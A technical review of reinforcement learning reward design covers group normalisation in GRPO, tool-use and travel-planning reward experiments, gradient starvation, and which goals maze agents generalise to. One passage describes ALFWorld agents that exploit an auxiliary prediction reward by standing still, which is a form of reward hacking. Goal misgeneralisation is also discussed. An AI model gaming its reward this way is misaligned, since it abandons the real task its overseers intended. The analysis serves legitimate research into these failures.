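Normalisation cancels any factor common to all the reward weights, so only their ratio affects the advantages. When just one component varies within the group, even the ratio has no effect. Suppose a model formats half of its answers properly but gets all of them wrong. The well-formatted answers have an advantage of 1 and the others −1, whether format is worth one point or a hundredth of a point. The model learns format first because its answers differ in format before they differ in correctness. Once all its answers are well formatted, subtracting the mean removes the format points, and the advantages depend only on correctness.

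The ratio matters when both components vary. Suppose that in a large group, half the answers have the right format and half are correct, independently of each other. If the reward for correctness is six times the reward for format, good format raises an answer's advantage by 0.33 and correctness raises it by 1.97. If it is only twice as large, the figures are 0.89 and 1.79. Lowering the ratio from six to two therefore nearly triples the effect of format but reduces the effect of correctness by less than a tenth.

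### Shifting weight from format to correctness

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, tested such ratios on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They used GRPO with four answers per prompt and 4,000 examples of tool use. Format earns 0 or 1. Correctness earns between −3 and 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values match a reference, so its range is six times as wide. They compared this fixed reward with three alternatives:

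- Equal maximum: correctness ranges from −1 to 1 throughout, so both components have a maximum of 1.
- Abrupt shift: correctness ranges from −1 to 1 for the first 30 steps, about a quarter of training. It then ranges from −3 to 3, and the reward for good format drops to 0.5.
- Gradual shift: the two ranges start equally wide, and correctness gains width at every step while format loses it.

The table gives overall accuracy in per cent on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a broad test of tool use.

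| Model | Fixed reward | Equal maximum | Abrupt shift | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 46.2 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 53.0 | 51.8 | 50.7 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.1 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

The abrupt shift did worst on all three models, and the gradual shift did best on two. Qian and colleagues conclude that a smooth transition from easy to hard goals helps learning. But the comparison doesn't isolate smoothness, because the two shifts also end with different reward ranges. By the paper's formulas, the range for correctness ends up twelve times as wide as the range for format under the abrupt shift, but only three times as wide under the gradual one. The paper also reports one score per setting, with no spread across runs, and on the two Qwen models the gradual shift differed from the fixed reward by less than one point.

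The scores for separate skills are more informative. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ordinary tool calls stayed between 78.0 and 78.6 per cent under all four schemes. The results differed much more in how often the model recognised that none of the available tools fitted the request, a goal that the training data did not explicitly include. It scored 56.4 per cent with the fixed reward, 16.4 with equal maximums, 10.6 with the abrupt shift and 57.2 with the gradual shift. These differences were much smaller for the two larger models.

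Removing partial credit, so that only an exact match of the whole set of tool calls counted as correct, also lowered overall accuracy. It fell from 46.2 to 36.7 per cent on the smallest model, from 53.0 to 51.4 on the larger Qwen model and from 44.1 to 36.0 on Llama. The change damaged different skills in different models. The smallest model again lost most of its ability to reject unsuitable tools, while Llama kept that ability but its accuracy on ordinary calls fell from 74.4 to 52.0 per cent.

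Qian and colleagues also tried adding a reward of up to one point for longer reasoning. The models wrote more, but accuracy fell to 33.2 per cent on the smallest model and 48.9 per cent on the larger Qwen model, and rose by less than a percentage point on Llama. Group normalisation may explain this. Until answers reach the target length, nearly every group contains answers of different lengths. When the answers in a group are equally correct and equally well formatted, length alone determines which ones the update favours.

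### When every attempt fails

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* examines an extreme case of a minor reward taking over. Its main experiments use ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, in which an agent has up to 50 steps to, for example, find an object and put it somewhere. Success pays 10 and failure 0. The experiments add a reward for predicting the next observation. At each step the model states what it expects, such as its location and whether any objects will be visible, and a program scores the prediction with a number $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent then receives

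$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \sum_t r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_T-\Phi_0),$$

with $\lambda=0.1$. Over a whole episode the extra reward is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

The shaping theorem doesn't cover the prediction reward, despite its resemblance to potential-based shaping, because $\Phi$ depends on the policy's own predictions as well as the state. Normalisation does the most damage. When every attempt in a group fails, only the small extra terms differ, and dividing by their spread cancels $\lambda$. If one of four failed attempts earns 0.1 for its predictions and the others earn nothing, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs is −0.58. These are the same advantages as in a group with one success worth 10 and three failures, and reducing $\lambda$ to 0.01 doesn't change them. The cancellation stops only when the differences in prediction reward are as small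 as those in a minor penalty for invalid actions, or as small as the constant that prevents division by zero.

The training program amplified the effect further by treating every step of every attempt as a separate sample and normalising up to 200 of them together. In failed groups, advantages reached 5 to 9 in size, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

Every ALFWorld run collapsed if it kept the prediction reward throughout, left the division unchanged and used all groups, including those in which every attempt failed. Models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters reached zero success after 30, 85 and 65 of 150 training steps, while their predictions became perfect. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 gave final success rates of 1, 0 and 1 per cent. The collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, repeated its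 previous action 93 per cent of the time and made almost no invalid moves. It had learned to stay where nothing changes, which makes the next observation easiest to predict. The title alludes to an old puzzle about why a mind that minimises surprise, as some theories propose, does not simply sit in a dark room.

The process is self-reinforcing because an agent that stays put succeeds less often, so more groups consist entirely of failures and the prediction reward controls more of the training. The share of all-failed groups rose to 100 per cent and stayed there in two runs that recorded it.

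The table shows how the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate varied with its training. Rates are percentages over 140 episodes, in rooms the model had seen in training and in new ones.

| Training | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only, with division (mean of three runs) | 44.1 | 41.9 |
| Prediction reward, with division | below 1 | 0 |
| Prediction reward, with division, all-failed groups dropped | 40.7 | 35.7 |
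| Prediction reward, mean subtracted but no division | 52.9 | 40.7 |
| Task reward only, mean subtracted but no division | 57.9 | 44.3 |

Leaving out the division by the spread within a group prevented the collapse completely. Dropping the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented it, but had a drawback. Phasing out the prediction reward worked early in training but not later. Removing the division after a model had collapsed did not help, since an agent that never succeeds gets no task signal to learn from. Methods without this division, such as PPO, did not collapse under the same prediction reward. A random reward that the model could not influence lowered performance but did not cause the full collapse, so the collapse seems to require a reward that the policy can learn to control.

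Even with the collapse prevented, no version of the prediction reward clearly beat the task reward alone. The last row of the table is also relevant to the dispute about dividing by the spread. Without the division, success was 14 points higher in familiar rooms but only 2 points higher in new ones. That row comes from a single run, and with 140 episodes, the uncertainty is about 8 points either way.

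The paper also provides the same information as a label, training the model directly to write out the correct prediction. At 4 billion parameters, this raised average success in familiar rooms to 59.5 per cent. However, shuffled predictions that did not match the situation worked even better in both matched comparisons, so the gain did not come from learning to predict. At 8 billion parameters, two of three runs with correct labels fell to zero success. The label loss does not pass through the group normalisation, so using labels removed that cause of collapse but left others.

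Most of these variants were run only once, and all used Qwen models. The cancellation of $\lambda$ follows from the algebra, so it holds for any model. How often it leads to collapse depends on how long all-failed groups remain common and on what the extra reward encourages.

### Four rewards for travel planning

When every attempt in a group fails, partial credit for the task itself also supplies the whole training signal, but amplifying that signal can help, because an agent that satisfies more of a user's requirements is usually closer to success. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several amounts of partial credit and tested the resulting models on a different kind of task.

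Their agents plan trips in TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency with six search tools. A checker applies up to eight commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and up to five hard constraints, such as the budget. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check. The four rewards are:

- Dense: the share of checks passed in each category, plus a point for each category passed in full, plus a point for success.
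- Semi-sparse: a point for each category passed in full and a point for success, so a complete success earns 3 and a plan that passes one category earns 1.
- Sparse: a point for success and nothing else.
- Staged: the dense reward for two passes through the data, the semi-sparse reward for two and the sparse reward for one.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes by supervised learning on 1,198 successful plans from a larger model, which taught them the procedure. They then trained each model with GRPO on 1,000 new queries, using eight attempts per query and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Only the reward differed between runs of the same size. The table gives, as percentages, the success rate on 1,000 test trips and the average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions, which the agents answered using a Wikipedia search tool.

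| Training | 1.5B trips | 1.5B questions | 3B trips | 3B questions | 7B trips | 7B questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 6.9 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 30.7 | 19.7 | 41.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 31.6 | 62.8 | 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 25.6 | 48.2 | 34.2 | 58.9 | 42.9 |
| Sparse | 33.8 | 21.8 | 46.6 | 31.6 | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 16.9 | 49.9 | 35.0 | 57.0 | 41.1 |

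At 7 billion parameters, the model trained with the dense reward was the best at planning trips but the worst at answering questions. It scored 36.7 per cent on the questions, 5.2 points below the supervised model it started from, while the model trained with the semi-sparse reward scored a point above that supervised model. At 1.5 billion parameters, the staged reward produced the best trip planning but the worst question answering of the four rewards. At 3 billion, it produced the best results on both. Success on the training task therefore did not predict success on other tasks, even among models with the same starting point, data and algorithm.

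To explain the loss at 7 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues suggest that overly dense, task-specific rewards make a model overfit to the format of TravelPlanner. Their results only partly support this. The sparse reward contains no partial credit, yet it also left the 7-billion-parameter model below its starting point, at 38.7 per cent. At 3 billion parameters, the densest and sparsest rewards led to the same score on the questions. Every reward improved the two smaller models over their supervised starting points. The most consistent pattern is that the semi-sparse reward beat both the dense and the sparse one on the questions at all three sizes, by between 1.3 and 6.2 points.

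Another possible explanation is that the dense reward moves the model further from its starting point. Shares of checks passed differ between attempts even when none succeeds, so after normalisation nearly every group produces a full-strength update. With the sparse reward, a group in which all attempts fail produces no update. Without a penalty for drift, this difference alone might make the model trained on the dense reward lose more of its earlier skills. Comparing the models at equal distances from their starting point would test this, but the researchers chose each model's final version by its success on separate TravelPlanner queries, which favours planning over all other abilities. This explanation also doesn't account for the sparse reward's poor results.

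The paper reports one score for each setting, with no repeated training runs or error bars. This matters most for the rankings on trips, where the best reward at each model size led the next best by only 1.1 to 1.9 points. With 1,000 test trips, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of trips alone. The fall on the questions at 7 billion parameters is less likely to be due to the choice of test questions, because the model trained on the dense reward did worse than the supervised model on all seven question sets, although Bamboogle accounts for over 40 per cent of the total fall. But all seven scores come from one trained model, and a second training run could give different results.

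Another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of how much that might matter. The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model with the staged reward on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 queries, keeping the number of updates the same. Average accuracy was 33.8, 33.4, 33.6, 35.0 and 32.2 per cent, respectively. They consider 1,000 queries the ideal amount, but the figures could also reflect chance differences of a point or two between runs. Such differences would be about as large as most of those between rewards at 3 billion parameters. The 8.7-point gap between the semi-sparse and staged rewards at 1.5 billion parameters is probably too large to be chance, but nobody has explained why the same schedule should rank last at one size and first at the next.

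The study shows that performance on another task can differ greatly when only the reward changes. It doesn't show that density caused the differences, or which features of the input the models learned to rely on. The researchers also acknowledge that answering questions with a search tool is only one kind of new task.

In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on mathematics, programming, web and app tasks, with three runs per setting. They measured how performance on held-out tasks improved with more training tasks, more environments or more attempts at the same tasks. Switching from a reward for the outcome alone to a denser one with at least three intermediate signals had the same effect as collecting 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts. The switch did not change how quickly performance improved with more environments or more tasks.

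That is a modest benefit, because extra attempts help little. In the law that He and colleagues fitted for an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, the part of the loss that depends on the number of attempts $D$ is proportional to $D^{-0.11}$. Multiplying $D$ by 2.1 therefore reduces that part by only 8 per cent, while doubling the number of environments reduces the part that depends on environments by about a quarter. In these experiments dense rewards let the agent learn more from each attempt, but they did not replace varied experience. The tests used only the kind of task the agent was trained on, so they do not show whether a dense reward damages unrelated skills.

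### Reward density in robot control

A robotics experiment suggests the opposite of the result from the 7-billion-parameter travel planner. In *SA-VLA*, Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction, and tested it in simulated scenes with altered camera and starting positions. The sparse reward was given only for completing the task. The dense reward added to this 0.3 times the progress at each step, measured as the reduction in the distance between gripper and object and then between object and destination. Moving away from the target reduced the reward by as much as approaching it increased it, which avoids the loophole that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles.

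| Training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.25 |
| Sparse reward | 77.5 |
| Dense reward | 83.0 |
| Dense reward and a new exploration method | 83.75 |

All four versions include the same module for spatial information. Reinforcement learning with the sparse reward lowered the model's score by almost six points. The dense reward avoided nearly all of that loss but did no better than leaving out reinforcement learning. The full method's half-point lead is too small to mean much with two random seeds per setting.

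This experiment is a weaker test of generalisation than the questions in the TravelPlanner study, because the three reinforcement learning models had trained on a small sample of the altered scenes. It used PPO, which lacks the group normalisation that amplifies small differences in reward under GRPO. The rewards also differ, because distance to an object means the same thing from any camera position, while TravelPlanner's checks on restaurants, rooms and budgets do not apply to factual questions.

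Pan and colleagues explain the result by which cues each reward credits. When reward arrives only at the end, any visual cue present in a successful attempt shares the credit, including cues that fail once the camera moves. A reward for progress at each step should give more of the credit to the positions of the objects. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured success rates, not which cues the model used.

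## How features compete for the learning signal

Most of the experiments described so far measured agents' performance, not which features of the input they used. For the two-cue task, a short calculation gives the weight of each feature after long training. For trained networks, the evidence on feature use comes from experiments that vary the data, the goals or the algorithm instead of the size of the reward.

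### The two cues after long training

Cue 1 points to the correct action in situation A and to the wrong one in B, and cue 2 is right in both. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the logits of the correct action in the two situations. Then

$$z_A = w_2 + w_1, \qquad z_B = w_2 - w_1, \qquad w_1 = \tfrac12(z_A - z_B).$$

With exact average gradients and very small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \tfrac12\,(R_A g_A - R_B g_B), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \tfrac12\,(R_A g_A + R_B g_B),$$

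where $R$ is the reward for the correct action and $g = p(1-p)$. Adding the two equations gives $dz_A/dt = R_A g_A$, and subtracting them gives $dz_B/dt = R_B g_B$. Each logit therefore follows the curve given earlier for separate logits, $2z + 2\sinh z = Rt$. For large $z$ the left side is close to $e^z$, so $z \approx \ln(Rt)$. The time cancels in the difference between the logits:

$$w_1 \to \tfrac12\ln\frac{R_A}{R_B} = \tfrac12\ln 10 \approx 1.15.$$

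If cue 2 is missing, an agent with this weight follows cue 1 with probability $\sigma(1.15)$, or 76 per cent. With equal rewards, the two logits are always equal and the weight on cue 1 stays at zero. The table shows how training proceeds for rewards of 10 and 1.

| Training time | Correct in A | Correct in B | Weight on cue 1 | Weight on cue 2 | Follows cue 1 if cue 2 is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
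| 1 | 87% | 56% | 0.81 | 1.06 | 69% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 87% | 1.32 | 3.19 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 1.19 | 5.70 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 1.16 | 8.05 | 76% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 1.15 | none | 76% |

The agent ends up behaving nearly perfectly in both situations but has a lasting tendency to follow the misleading cue. B's tenfold lag in training time leaves a fixed gap of $\ln 10$ between the logits.

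The weight on cue 2 grows without limit, so cue 1 matters less and less when cue 2 is clearly visible. Cue 1 can still determine the outcome when cue 2 is faint. If cue 2 appears at a tenth of its usual strength and contradicts cue 1, the agent follows cue 1 more often than not until a training time of about 32,000.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The example leaves out most of what happens in a real network. It assumes plain gradient ascent without sampling noise, two equally common situations, cues of equal strength, and no penalty or bonus besides the reward. The starting weights affect the path of learning but not its limit. The other assumptions matter to different degrees.

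Doubling the strength of cue 1 greatly changes the course of learning. Early updates from A then do more harm than good in B, where the success rate falls from 50 to about 17 per cent before recovering. In the long run, the weight on cue 1 is half what it was at the original strength. This exactly offsets the doubling, so the agent again follows the cue 76 per cent of the time.

The Adam optimiser also changes the path the weights take during training. In an idealised version that moves every weight by the same amount per step, both weights rise together until each is about 1.8, when the update for cue 1 changes sign. At that point the agent is right 97 per cent of the time in A and 50 per cent in B, and when cue 1 appears alone, the agent follows it 86 per cent of the time.

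An entropy bonus changes the limit. With temperature $\eta$, the best logit in each situation is $R/\eta$, so the weight on cue 1 tends to $(R_A - R_B)/2\eta$. This limit depends on the difference between the rewards, whereas without the bonus it depends on the logarithm of their ratio. At $\eta = 1$ the weight tends to 4.5, and the agent follows cue 1 99 per cent of the time when that cue appears alone. With the much smaller bonuses common in practice, training would end long before the logits reached these limits.

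### Example weights in supervised learning

Importance weighting in supervised learning, which multiplies the loss on some training examples by a larger number, closely resembles giving unequal rewards. If the two-cue agent learned from labels, with weights of 10 and 1 on the two situations, its logits would satisfy $z + e^z - 1 = Rt$. They would again grow like $\ln(Rt)$, and the weight on cue 1 would have the same limit. Making the reward in a situation ten times as large also has the same effect on the average update as making that situation occur ten times as often.

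Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested importance weights on a range of network architectures and datasets. The weights affected the networks early in training, but their effect diminished with further training as long as the network could separate the classes. Penalising large network parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network. The theoretical paper *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) finds that importance weights affect the speed of convergence in linear models with separable data.

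The two-cue example fits this pattern only in part. The weight on cue 1 falls from 76 per cent of the weight on cue 2 at time 1 to 14 per cent at time 1,000, consistent with a fading effect. But when cue 2 is absent, the model's output depends on the absolute weight on cue 1, which does not fade. This is possible because the weights never settle. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that when a model can separate the data, the usual classification loss has no minimum at finite weights, so the optimiser determines which of many perfect solutions the model approaches. Changing the optimiser, for example to Adam, changes which solution that is.

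These results are a reason to doubt that unequal rewards have large permanent effects in big networks that master every situation. They are weaker evidence against such effects when training stops early, as it often does, or includes an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

### Gradient starvation

Features can compete even when they always agree, because a stronger feature can remove most of the error from which the agent would have learned a weaker one. Suppose two cues always point to the correct action, one with strength 3 and the other with strength 1. Each weight's update is the same error multiplied by the strength of its cue, so the first weight grows three times as fast. When the combined logit reaches 4 and the agent is right 98 per cent of the time, the weights are 1.2 and 0.4. With only the weaker cue, the agent is right 60 per cent of the time. If both cues had strength 1, both weights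 would be 2 at the same combined logit, and the agent would be right 88 per cent of the time with either cue alone.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described it for features that differ in frequency, where the most frequent ones slow the learning of the rest. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a fuller theory. They define features as the independent directions in which a network's output can respond to training. Each feature has a strength $s$, and $z^*$ is the trained network's response to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

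$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to feature 2. They prove that this happens whenever feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the training examples couple them slightly. The proof covers two-class problems, a cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights, and very wide networks whose features stay fixed during training. Because the inequality concerns the end of training, starvation in this setting is more than a delay.

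Their simplest experiment uses points in a plane that belong to two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly made a straight boundary possible, with a margin of only 0.1. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate, although its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, Adam, dropout and penalties on the weights did not bring back the curved boundary, but a penalty on the squared logits did. This penalty keeps the network from becoming very confident, and in the theory it stops the learning of one feature from affecting the learning of another.

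The policy gradient contains the same fading error, so starvation should occur in reinforcement learning too. If both cues are right in the same situation, raising the reward for that situation speeds up learning of both equally and leaves their proportions unchanged. Unequal rewards shift the balance only between features that are useful in different situations, as in the two-cue task.

In the extreme case, the low-reward situation gives no reward. Only A then produces updates, and because both cues predict success equally well there, their weights stay equal throughout training. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) states a general form of this for language models. If an easily learned shortcut already accounts for the reward, and the features of sound reasoning do not help predict it any better, then training on outcomes permits a solution that uses only the shortcut. The theorem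 shows that such a solution exists, but not that training will find it.

### Competition when the policy generates its own data

A reinforcement learner that neglects a feature may also stop producing the examples it needs to learn that feature. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that learn several things with shared parameters. Progress on one can hold back the others, and performance then rises in steps separated by plateaus. The agent learns one thing at a time even where learning everything in parallel would be better. The fall in B to 17 per cent when cue 1 is twice as strong is a small example of the same interference.

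A good answer can also compete with a mediocre one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a policy whose best output has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5 per cent. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and starts at 50 per cent, and all other outputs have a reward of −1. The expected reward therefore starts at zero, and an output's score changes in proportion to its probability, its reward and the squared length of its feature vector, which is 1.5 long for the best output and 1 for the mediocre one. If their features have nothing in common, the mediocre output's score rises about three and a half times as fast, and the best output at first becomes less likely. Under other relations between the features, the best output's probability never falls, even though the rewards are the same. A designer therefore cannot tell from the rewards alone whether a mediocre answer will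 make the best one less likely at first.

Shorter problems can dominate early training even when every correct answer earns the same reward. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a small transformer that must carry out $L$ steps and is rewarded only for the final answer. It guesses correctly about once in $d$ attempts when there are $d$ possible answers, however long the problem is. But beyond a critical length, the gradient on its attention shrinks exponentially with $L$, because a lucky guess carries almost no information about which parts of the input mattered.

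### Which goals maze agents learn

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the most systematic measurements of feature use. Its agents see an 8-by-8 maze from above and have to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward is 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Some agents had one training stage of 3 million steps with PPO, and others had a second stage with the same goal or a different one.

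The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 with one stage and 96 with two. Brown and Young then tested each agent in 276 environments, each containing a different pair of objects drawn from 24 combinations of four colours and six shapes. They ran 100 episodes per environment and recorded which object the agent reached first.

Agents chose fairly consistently between unfamiliar objects, even though nothing in training determined how they should choose. Brown and Young used three quarters of each agent's choices to give every object an Elo score, a type of rating used for chess players. The scores predicted with 89.7 per cent accuracy which object the agent would prefer in the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting second object. It measures how coherent the preferences are, not whether the training history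 can predict them.

Four patterns appeared in the scores:

- Shape generally outweighed colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, the weakest.
- Preferences from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds.
- A feature shared by both goals became stronger, and it blocked the feature that was new in the second stage. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than one trained on red crosses alone.
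- When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

### Latent policy gradients

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young simulate training with ten adjustable numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. They call the method latent policy gradients. An object has a vector $\phi$ that marks its colour and its shape, and its value to the agent is

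$$v = \phi\cdot S w,$$

where $w$ holds the ten numbers and the matrix $S$ describes how easily the network learns each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another. The simulated agent pursues a lone object with probability $\sigma(v)$. For each training stage the method takes 100 steps of gradient ascent on the success rate plus an entropy bonus with weight $\tau$, starting from the result of the previous stage. The gradient is

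$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,S^{\mathsf T}\phi,$$

so learning stops once the value of the goal reaches $1/\tau$. How much a stage can still teach depends on how far the goal's value falls short of that level when the stage begins.

Most of the observed effects also appear in a simplified case where all features are independent and equally easy to learn, all values start at zero, and $\tau = 0.5$, so the target is 2. Training on a red diamond gives "red" and "diamond" a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a red cross, it already has a value of 1 because it is red. Training splits the missing 1 equally between "red" and "cross", which raises "red" to 1.5 and "cross" to 0.5 and leaves "diamond" at 1. Training on the red cross alone would have given "cross" a value of 1. Reversing the two stages swaps the values of "cross" and "diamond". An early goal blocks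 a later one by the same mechanism as gradient starvation, because the value already learned leaves less error to learn from.

In the full model, the entries of $SS^{\mathsf T}$ measure how strongly training on one feature affects the value of another. The diagonal entries measure how strongly each feature drives generalisation. They are 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and plusses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Shape therefore outweighs colour on average, but not for every object. If all values start at zero, shape contributes about two thirds of the value of a red cross after training on that object, but less than half the value of a red diamond. This matches the behaviour of two of the real agents, one of which mainly pursued crosses and the other mainly red objects.

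Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 constants to all 298 agents. The table compares their method with alternatives. Loss is the average KL divergence between observed and predicted outcomes, and accuracy is the share of clear preferences whose direction each method predicted correctly.

| Prediction method | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 87.7 |
| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 87.1 |
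| The same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3 |
| Equal probabilities for every outcome | 0.368 | – |
| Feature values fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 | – |

No method that adds up feature values can have a loss below 0.125 on these data, so the model is close to the best possible result for such methods. It also predicted well on new training histories, with a loss of 0.153 on agents left out of the fitting. Accuracy drops to 79.0 per cent when the comparison leaves out episodes in which the agent reached neither object, so part of the model's success comes from predicting how often an agent reaches any object. The order of the stages matters in individual cases, but including it barely improved the fit.

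The preference for shape may not carry over to other settings. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line and then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which shared only its colour with the original goal, 89 per cent of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined this result with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified environment. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one of the image's three colour channels. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could change a preference for colour into one for shape. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than any single agent's preferences.

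The experiments varied the goals and the order of the stages but not the size of the reward. In the model, multiplying the success term by $R$ moves the point where learning stops from $1/\tau$ to $R/\tau$, so a first goal worth twice as much would end with twice the value and block a later goal more strongly. This prediction follows from the equations, but no one has yet tested it on an agent.

### Value learning and the features it produces

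The agents in those mazes learned mainly through policy gradients. Algorithms that learn values, such as Q-learning, can form different features from the same rewards, partly because their temporal-difference (TD) updates rely on the estimated value of the next state. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, found that TD learning easily leads to networks in which learning about one state affects other states too little, while supervised learning seemed to have the opposite effect.

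Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced the effect to the order in which TD learning corrects its errors. They split the error in the values into patterns across the states. Each pattern has a number $\lambda$, close to 1 if it changes little from one state to the next and negative if it tends to change sign at every step. For a table of values under a fixed policy, the error in a pattern shrinks as

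$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, TD learning shrinks a constant error at a rate of 0.01 and an error that alternates in sign from one state to the next at a rate of 1.99, which is 199 times as fast. Training directly on observed returns would shrink both at the same rate. A TD learner therefore fits abrupt differences between neighbouring states first and the overall shape of the value function last. A network that fits these abrupt differences early in training may learn to treat every state separately.

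To test this, the researchers took one training step on each of many transitions and recorded how it changed the predictions for the others. DQN agents trained on Atari games with frequent rewards came to behave much like lookup tables, in that updating one state had little effect on others, while agents trained without any reward did not. In ProcGen, a suite of games with randomly generated levels, updating one state affected others less in value networks that shared no layers with a policy than in the other networks, at least early in training. Training a fresh network to imitate the finished policy removes the influence of the early targets, and this improved scores on new levels in several of the games.

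Very rare rewards cause the opposite problem. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) estimated how many independent directions the last hidden layer uses to tell 5,000 states apart. This number stayed high in Pong, where points are frequent. It tended to fall in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may go a very long time without reward, and in some agents the features of all states became almost identical. Such an agent learns slowly even when it finds a reward, because its network can no longer separate the states that led there. Training the network to make unrelated predictions as well kept its features more varied and improved play in Montezuma's Revenge, but it could hurt play in complex games with frequent rewards. Both studies varied the frequency of rewards but not their size.

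*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared the features that DQN and PPO learned in a labyrinth with six successive left-or-right choices. The networks were identical up to the output layer, and both algorithms solved the maze. DQN gave similar internal representations to places that play the same role in the maze, such as mirror-image junctions equally far from the goal. PPO gave similar representations to places that call for the same action. These groupings overlap very little, since only 5 per cent of the pairs of places that share a best action also play the same role. A third algorithm, which learns values but collects its data as PPO does, produced features like DQN's, so the difference seems to come from what the network learns to output.

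*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* gives an example, based on earlier work by Lehnert and colleagues, of why this could matter in a new task. On a three-by-three grid with a reward in the right-hand column, the best action is always to move right, so a policy does not need to distinguish the nine cells, but predicting the reward requires knowing the column. If the reward moves to the middle column, the best action depends on the column, so features that encode only "move right" cannot support the new policy, while features that encode the column still can.

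Halvagal and colleagues found that training DQN on one Atari game usually helped it learn another, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse. The experiment used three games and three seeds, and it shows that features correlate with transfer, not that they cause it. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that value learning generalises poorly, because the two measure different things. A network can group equivalent places together by the end of training even if each update during training spread to few other states. Neither result shows that one type of algorithm generalises better overall.

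### The missing experiment on reward size

No published experiment appears to have varied the size of the reward between situations and measured which features the agent used. In the closest work, Qian and colleagues varied the reward weights for tool use but measured benchmark scores rather than feature use, while Brown and Young measured feature use at a single reward size.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a network that learns to predict rewards from examples weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. The temperature $\beta$ controls how stable early feature learning is, and the best temperature for learning features need not be best for the final policy. Scaling up the rewards has the same effect on these weights as lowering the temperature. The analysis covers reward models with idealised random inputs, not agents that act.

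Brown and Young's mazes could be used to test directly whether larger rewards have the same effect as more frequent experience. In one kind of maze, both the colour and the shape of an object would mark the goal, and in the other the colour would mark a decoy. One group of agents would receive ten times as much reward in the first kind as in the second. Another group would receive equal rewards but meet the first kind ten times as often. After training, testing the agents on objects with a familiar colour and an unfamiliar shape would show how much they rely on colour. If only the average gradient matters, the two groups should rely on it equally. Any difference would have to come from something the two-cue calculation leaves out, such as sampling noise, the entropy bonus or the value network.

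## When a wrong goal survives training

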